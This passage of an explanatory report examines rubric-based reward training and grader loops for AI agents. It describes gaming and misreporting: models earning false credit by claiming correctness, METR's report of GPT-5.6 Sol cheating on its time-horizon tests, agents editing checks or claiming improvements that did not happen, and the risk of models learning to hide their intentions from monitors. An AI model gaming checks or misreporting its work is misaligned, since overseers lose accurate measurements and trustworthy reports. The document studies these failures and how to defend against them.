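Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. None of these methods returned the model to its starting score on the physicians' criteria, although they improved the other score. Training the model to imitate good answers, without rewards, raised its score on the physicians' criteria to 66.3 but lowered its results on difficult science questions.

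The overall mark did as well as the groups, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' result. But in Qin and colleagues' experiment on agent logs, separate checklist answers predicted success better than an overall score. That experiment did not train a model to raise either score. A checklist that works well for grading finished work may need a different scoring rule for training.

Another remedy is to hide some of the criteria. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of them from the reward at each update, so the model couldn't count on any one criterion earning points. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same remaining criteria to grade all the answers to a question.

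With about half the criteria removed at random, Claude's average score for the science answers late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% with the full list. For medicine, it was 30.1% compared with 28.2%. The peak scores hardly changed. Random removal slowed the decline but didn't stop it: the science score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full list. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

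Duplicate criteria weaken this remedy. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both will be absent only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they removed similar criteria together.

Criteria that never count towards the reward can serve as hidden checks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the physicians' criteria this way. Judged by the training score alone, everything would have seemed to be going well. The criteria have to stay hidden, because if a developer keeps adjusting the training to raise the hidden score, that score becomes another target.

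Developers can also stop training once the real improvement ends. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an easily computed sign of this in the model's probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. With the weaker grader, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 updates of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training grader's score showed no sign of that peak.

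A stronger grader reduces false credit but costs more to run, and it can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. A stricter grading procedure may be cheaper. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned high marks by claiming their answers were correct. The researchers regraded the answers and required the grader to quote the text that met each criterion, so that a claim alone would earn no credit.

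Better criteria could also help. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faults in a rubric before training. Other researchers have proposed revising criteria during training, because a list written beforehand can miss faults that appear only as the model changes. Mahmoud and colleagues suggested this as a next step but didn't test it.

### Is a list easier to game than a single score?

Supporters of explicit criteria point out that reward models have the same problem. As Yang and colleagues note, earlier research found that training on a reward model's score also made quality rise, peak and fall. A single score makes it hard to tell what the model is exploiting, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues could use a list of criteria to find which ones were giving false credit and sort the errors by cause, which gives developers something to fix. A narrow criterion that requires evidence also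 leaves less room for a false claim than a general question about quality.

The objection is that a list divides quality into separate targets, some of them very easy to hit. A response can then earn a high total while missing the key advice, which a grader giving one overall mark might notice. Criteria can also shape the work more directly if the model reads them. For example, the phrase "museum quality" made Anthropic's web pages look more alike.

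Keeping the list of checks secret gives only limited protection. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the models saw the questions but not the rubrics during training, and they still learned to exploit the rubrics through the rewards.

Viswanathan and colleagues' results favour checklists for following detailed instructions, but they don't settle which kind of score is easier to game. Testing that would require training a model on each kind of score for long enough to see which model's independent ratings fall further. For now, the most promising use of a checklist may be to have the grader read it and then give one overall mark, which keeps the criteria visible without assigning each one a fixed number of points.

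### When cheating changes the measurement

A model can also exploit the checks during a test, when it isn't being trained. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June while trying to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. It isn't how long the model itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

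METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
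| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The 270-hour estimate is nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing ones.

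METR didn't trace the cheating to a particular kind of training, and it thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. But the figures show how much can depend on checking how a model got its result, since relying only on whether the tests passed would have given the highest estimate.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. If a future model appears to cheat much less, it may have become more honest or merely better at avoiding detection. METR says that testers can't establish which from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

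## Do acceptance checks make autonomous agent workflows more reliable?

Checks can also run while an agent works, to decide whether it may stop. The agent makes an attempt and a grader applies the checks. If the work fails, the agent gets the reasons and tries again. The shop owner could then ask for a new checkout page in the evening and expect one that has passed the checks by morning.

One simple version, which developers call the Ralph loop, is a script that keeps restarting the agent on the same files. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reports that OpenAI added its own version to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Anthropic and LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offer similar loops. The loops differ mainly in who decides that the work is finished and what evidence that grader can see.

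### How the loops work

In Claude Code, the user types /goal followed by a condition, such as that every test in a folder passes, and Claude starts work immediately. When Claude finishes a turn, the program sends the condition and the conversation so far to a grader, a small, fast model, instead of returning control to the user. The grader gives a verdict with a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. The loop ends in success if the condition is met, or in a recorded failure if the grader judges it impossible.

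Anthropic explains that this grader cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what has appeared in the conversation. That is enough if Claude runs the tests and the results appear there. If Claude merely writes that the page looks fine on a phone, the grader has only that claim to judge by. Users who want a firmer check can set up a *stop hook*, which can run a script at the end of every turn.

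Anthropic's Outcomes service grades each draft against a whole rubric. It starts a new grader each time, with the same model and tools as the agent but without the agent's conversation. The grader opens the deliverable, marks each criterion and lists the gaps for the agent to fix. The service allows three rounds by default and 20 at most.

In Nowicki and Bhat's example, a brief on fast chargers had to take an operator's net loss from its annual or quarterly report. The second draft cited a seemingly suitable document on the US financial regulator's website, but the grader rejected it because it was a press release. The third draft cited the annual report and passed. The whole run took 13 minutes.

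LangChain's version also uses a separate grader, and the developer chooses the grader's tools. In *Introducing Rubrics*, Seshadri and Runkle (2026) had an agent write a function that finds duplicates in a list. The first attempt looked correct, but when the grader ran the tests, the function crashed on a list that contained other lists. The agent fixed this in the second round. According to LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, a grader with no tools has to rely on the conversation, as in Claude Code.

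Codex lets the working model decide when a goal is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* instructs the model to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test results, before marking the goal complete. This is better than accepting a claim of completion without evidence, but the model is still checking its own work.

| Loop | Who decides that the work is done | What they can examine | Built-in limit |
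|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's /goal | A small separate model | The conversation | Stops after several turns in which Claude uses no tools |
| Outcomes | A fresh grader on the agent's own model | The deliverable, with the agent's tools | 3 rounds, or up to 20 |
| LangChain's rubrics | A separate grader, often on a cheaper model | The conversation, and whatever its tools can reach | 3 rounds, unless the developer changes it |
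| Codex goals | The agent | Files, tests and logs it can open | A spending budget, if the user sets one |

### Writing a condition for a loop

Anthropic advises /goal users to give one measurable end state, say how Claude should prove it, and name anything that must not change. An OpenAI example with all three parts asks Codex to bring a checkout's p95 latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) below 120 milliseconds on a particular benchmark while every correctness test still passes. The work isn't done if latency falls from 180 to only 135 milliseconds, or if it reaches 110 but a correctness test now fails. Without the correctness requirement, an agent could speed up the checkout by skipping the check that goods are in stock.

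OpenAI also suggests specifying which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose what to try next, and when it should report that it is stuck. It advises against goals such as "Make this better" because Codex could not reliably determine when to stop. For goals that are hard to define, OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends asking Codex to interview the user and draft the goal.

"Look right" can work as a goal if there is something to compare the page with. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* includes a request to rebuild a project with different technology while keeping every screen looking exactly the same, so the old screens serve as the reference. The owner of the checkout page has only the mock-up and the list of checks. A reasonable condition would be that all the compulsory checks pass, that Claude prints the full results, and that it does not edit the checks, the mock-up or any other page.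 The owner could add "stop after 10 turns".

Nowicki and Bhat seem to give the opposite advice about proof. They warn against prescribing a particular command in a rubric, because if the command isn't available, the check never runs and nobody notices. Their grader, though, has tools and can gather the evidence another way. Since the /goal grader can't, it makes sense in that loop to name the command and require its output.

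They also recommend telling the grader what to ignore. Otherwise it may keep sending the work back over style issues nobody asked about, and the agent may use its remaining rounds on those.

### Anthropic's full-stack experiment

The engineer who ran the museum website experiment also tried these ideas on whole applications, and Anthropic published the results in the same March 2026 article. The engineer asked a single agent and a team of three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games, with tools to draw characters, build levels and play them.

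The planner agent expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The engineer told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would carry over into everything built on it. The generator then wrote the program one sprint at a time. The grader opened the running program in a browser, used it as a customer would, and scored the sprint on several criteria. The sprint failed if any score was below the minimum.

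Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The grader checked that the generator was proposing the right thing to build, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The contract for the third sprint, on the level editor, had 27 criteria. This process is close to how agile teams work, except that no customer takes part, so if both agents misunderstand the request, the contract will contain the misunderstanding.

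The single agent's program looked fine until the engineer tried to play a game and the characters on screen didn't respond to the controls. The game worked in the team's version, although a character could overlap with a platform and a high wall blocked the way through one level. The team cost over 20 times as much as the single agent.

The engineer reports one run of each setup for this request, and besides the grader, the team had a planner and far more computing power. The single agent could have made 20 attempts for the same money, and one of them might have been playable. The comparison therefore supports the setup as a whole but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checks.

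The grader also needed several rounds of revision. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the program anyway. It tended to test only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Even then it missed small layout problems and bugs in features several menus deep.

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer tried to simplify the setup. A drastic cut made the results worse, so they removed one part at a time. The stronger model no longer needed the work divided into sprints, and the grader could run at the end of the build. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator built a program with fewer features. The grader still helped with work at the edge of what the model could do alone, but for easier work it only added to the cost.

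In a later run, the team built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The grader found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button didn't work. A user would notice either fault within minutes, so the check was worth having. But Claude can't hear, so the grader was less useful for judging whether the music was good.

### Comparisons with and without checks

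Anthropic claims in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) that agents' success rate was up to 10 points higher with Outcomes than with ordinary repeated prompting, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. On its internal benchmarks, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint slides.

Anthropic's figures are plausible, but nobody outside the company can check them because it doesn't disclose the number of tasks, the models, the success rates before and after, or how it decided that a task had succeeded. "Up to 10 points" describes the best case. The 10.1% could be percentage points or a relative increase, so starting from 50% it could mean a rise to about 60% or about 55%.

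In an independent test, *EdgeBench* (2026) compared three setups for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which worked for up to 12 hours per task. Besides a standard setup, it tested a goal mode, where the agent sets a goal and marks it complete once validated, and a Ralph loop, where each restarted agent reads progress notes and a grader's feedback. Both often did better than the standard setup, though not for every task and model. The standard setup already prevented the agent from quitting early, so the gains came from something else, perhaps from keeping the goal and notes in view.

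*Verify by Doing* (2026) tested a system whose grader normally inspects the work to gather new evidence. When the grader could only assess the existing record, the average score on a set of automation tasks fell by 2.7 percentage points. Preventing the system from revising its grading instructions lowered the score by 1.6 points.

*Vestrum* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Its program tries out changes to an agent's setup and keeps those that help. On Terminal-Bench, it kept none of the graders that reviewed finished work, but kept procedures for repairing particular kinds of failure. In other settings, it kept checks that act earlier, such as one that runs before the agent commits to a rule it has inferred.

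A check may fail to help because the agent can't fix what the check finds. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this on 1,319 questions that a model usually got wrong. About 88% of the answers flagged as wrong were in fact wrong, but a second attempt repaired only about 12% of the wrong answers and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The best use of the flags raised accuracy from 27.8% to 29.0%, which could be chance. Perfect flags would have added at most 58 correct answers, compared with about 415 for perfect repairs.

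Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, changed only the agent's grader. The agent repeatedly revised an open-ended piece of work whose success depended on how simulated users responded. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the users' response stayed the same or got worse.

When the agent's own verdict decided whether to keep each change, the loop accepted every change and ended up 19% below the best version it had reached. A strong model that judged changes after reading the work, the changes and its own earlier verdicts did little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the work worse, and it rejected 38% of the improvements. But on another task, where success was visible in the work itself, the same model accepted no changes that made the work worse.

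This was a small pilot with simulated users, reported in a preliminary draft, but the contrast between the two tasks is still useful for the shop owner. A model can read the page to check whether the returns line is there, but it would need the shop's sales records to find out whether more people complete their purchase.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt at a step is good with probability *p*. The grader accepts good work with probability *a* and bad work with probability *f*, and the agent retries until the grader accepts something. The share of accepted work that is good is:

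q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.6 of being good, 60 of 100 attempts would be good. A grader that rejects 10% of good work and accepts 20% of bad work would accept 54 of those 60 and 8 of the 40 bad ones. So 54 of the 62 accepted attempts, or 87%, would be good.

For a job with ten steps that all have to be right, the chance of success is q¹⁰.

| Grader | Accepted work that is good | All ten steps good | Average attempts per step |
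|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Rejects 10% of good work, accepts 20% of bad | 87% | 25% | 1.6 |
| Rejects 10% of good work, accepts 5% of bad | 96% | 70% | 1.8 |
| Rejects 30% of good work, accepts 5% of bad | 95% | 63% | 2.3 |

Even a mediocre grader helps a lot, because without one the agent would almost never complete all ten steps. Most of the remaining failures come from false accepts. A grader that rejects three times as much good work requires more attempts but barely lowers the quality of the accepted work, which supports Nowicki and Bhat's preference for strictness.

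Real loops also limit the number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying *q* by the probability that the grader accepts any attempt within that limit. With the first grader and three attempts per step, that probability is 94.5%, so about 43% of ten-step runs would reach the limit at some step and stop. Those stops are at least visible, unlike false accepts.

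The assumed rate of false accepts is realistic for some checks. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two small models kept trying until their work passed a set of public checks, and the accepted work then went through separate final tests. One model failed these tests on 25 of 69 accepted attempts, and the other on 11 of 62. The public checks had accepted 39% and 16% of all bad attempts, respectively, and rejected no good work.

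Accepted work is less likely to be good on harder steps, even if the grader stays the same. If only one attempt in five is good, the work the first grader accepts is good 53% of the time, because more of the attempts it checks are bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remained, passing solutions were more likely to be wrong. More retries therefore can't make up for a weak check, and where a hidden bug would do serious damage, it can be better to give up sooner.

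### When the agent and the grader share a blind spot

The formula treats the grader's mistakes as independent of the agent's, and each attempt as independent of the last. Suppose that on one step in ten, the agent and the grader misinterpret the request in the same way, for example by assuming that the shop's prices exclude tax. Every attempt at that step will be wrong, and the grader will accept the first one.

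If the grader had a blind spot on a tenth of the steps, all ten steps would be right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even if it made no other mistakes. With the grader that accepts 5% of ordinary bad work, the blind spot lowers the figure from 70% to 24%, about the same as with the much weaker grader before, and retrying doesn't help.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns of the same problem in economic theory, where one model proposes a proof and another tries to break it. If both accept a flawed intermediate result, the proof passes. The grader's failure to find a fault shows only that the attacks it tried didn't work. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that comparing several attempts has this weakness too, because choosing among candidates can't remove an error they all contain. The system therefore needs a separate step that challenges what the candidates agree on. The paper reports slightly better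 results when this step runs in a separate context from the one that settles disagreements.

A grader with a fresh context can't see the agent's reasoning, but Outcomes uses the same model for both, so they could easily share an assumption about tax. Quoting the shop's actual tax rule in the rubric would help, as would comparing the total with that of a real past order, because both use information that doesn't come from the model.

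### Loops that run too long, stop too soon or cannot succeed

An agent can keep working without making progress. Claude Code stops if Claude goes several turns without using a tool, but that check misses an agent that runs the same failing test all night, because each run uses a tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests looking for progress over the last three steps and handing the task to a person if there is none. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a simple rule flags a suspicious run, and a model then reads a summary of the last 24 actions. The researchers instruct the model to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a different test failing, because repeated failure can be part of solving a hard problem.

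The feedback may also be the problem. If every run reaches the limit with the same kind of complaint, Nowicki and Bhat advise looking at the rubric, since the agent evidently can't act on that complaint. For a user who doesn't want to read the logs, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends writing a limit on attempts into the condition itself, such as "stop after 5 tries".

Stopping too soon is usually harder to notice. Some models start wrapping up as they near the perceived limit of their context window, a behavior the Anthropic engineer saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lenient grader can also end the loop after the first draft.

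A run that stops at a limit can also look successful. LangChain's *RubricMiddleware* documentation warns that when grading ends in failure, an error or the maximum number of rounds, the program returns the agent's last answer unchanged. A developer who reads the answer but not the status could publish a page that failed every round. *openJiuwen* (2026), a system for long coding jobs, therefore distinguishes a verdict of "complete" or "blocked" from running out of time or attempts.

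Some conditions can't be met, such as closely matching a pale grey mock-up while also having a high contrast ratio. Claude Code has a verdict for impossible conditions, and Outcomes returns "failed" if the description and the rubric contradict each other. Without such a verdict, an agent can only keep trying or take a shortcut, such as editing the check. But a verdict of "impossible" can be wrong, since a grader that reads only the conversation may accept an agent's claim that it has tried everything. OpenAI asks for a report of what the agent tried, what it found and what would unblock it, which the owner can verify.

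### When a person should decide

Retrying works only if the agent can throw away a bad attempt. It can delete a draft page, but it can't take back an email to every customer or a payment to a supplier. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) therefore recommends human approval for anything irreversible. Setting a goal in Claude Code doesn't change which actions need permission, but people who want it to run overnight will often turn on the mode that approves actions automatically. The owner can let the agent work on a copy of the shop and keep control over what gets published. Keeping every earlier version also makes more steps reversible, and would have let Park and Choi's self-grading agent return to its best version.

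Matters of taste need a person for a different reason, since there may be no correct verdict. Anthropic says that Outcomes also works for subjective quality, and describes a writing product called Spiral that returns only drafts that meet a rubric based on editorial principles and the user's voice. That is a sensible way to screen out poor drafts, but it doesn't show which of the rest the user will like. Even professional video editors hardly agreed on where agents had done well. The owner could have the loop produce two or three pages that pass and choose between them.

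Disagreement between graders is another reason to ask a person. Suppose two graders each reject 10% of good work and accept 20% of bad work, independently of each other, and 60% of attempts are good. Both will accept about half of the attempts, and 97% of those will be good, compared with 87% for one grader alone. They will disagree on 24% of attempts, and slightly under half of those will be good. It is much more useful for a person to review these disagreements than the attempts both graders accepted. But graders that tend to make the same mistakes will agree on some wrong answers, so the owner should still look at a few of the accepted attempts.

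Sometimes graders disagree because the criterion depends on a decision nobody has made. One of OpenAI's sample goals has Codex stop when further changes would need "product or policy guidance". On the checkout page, one grader might accept a pre-ticked newsletter box and the other might reject it as pushy. Running the graders again won't settle this, so the shop's owner has to decide. The owner can then add the answer to the list so that the loop doesn't stop for the same question next time.
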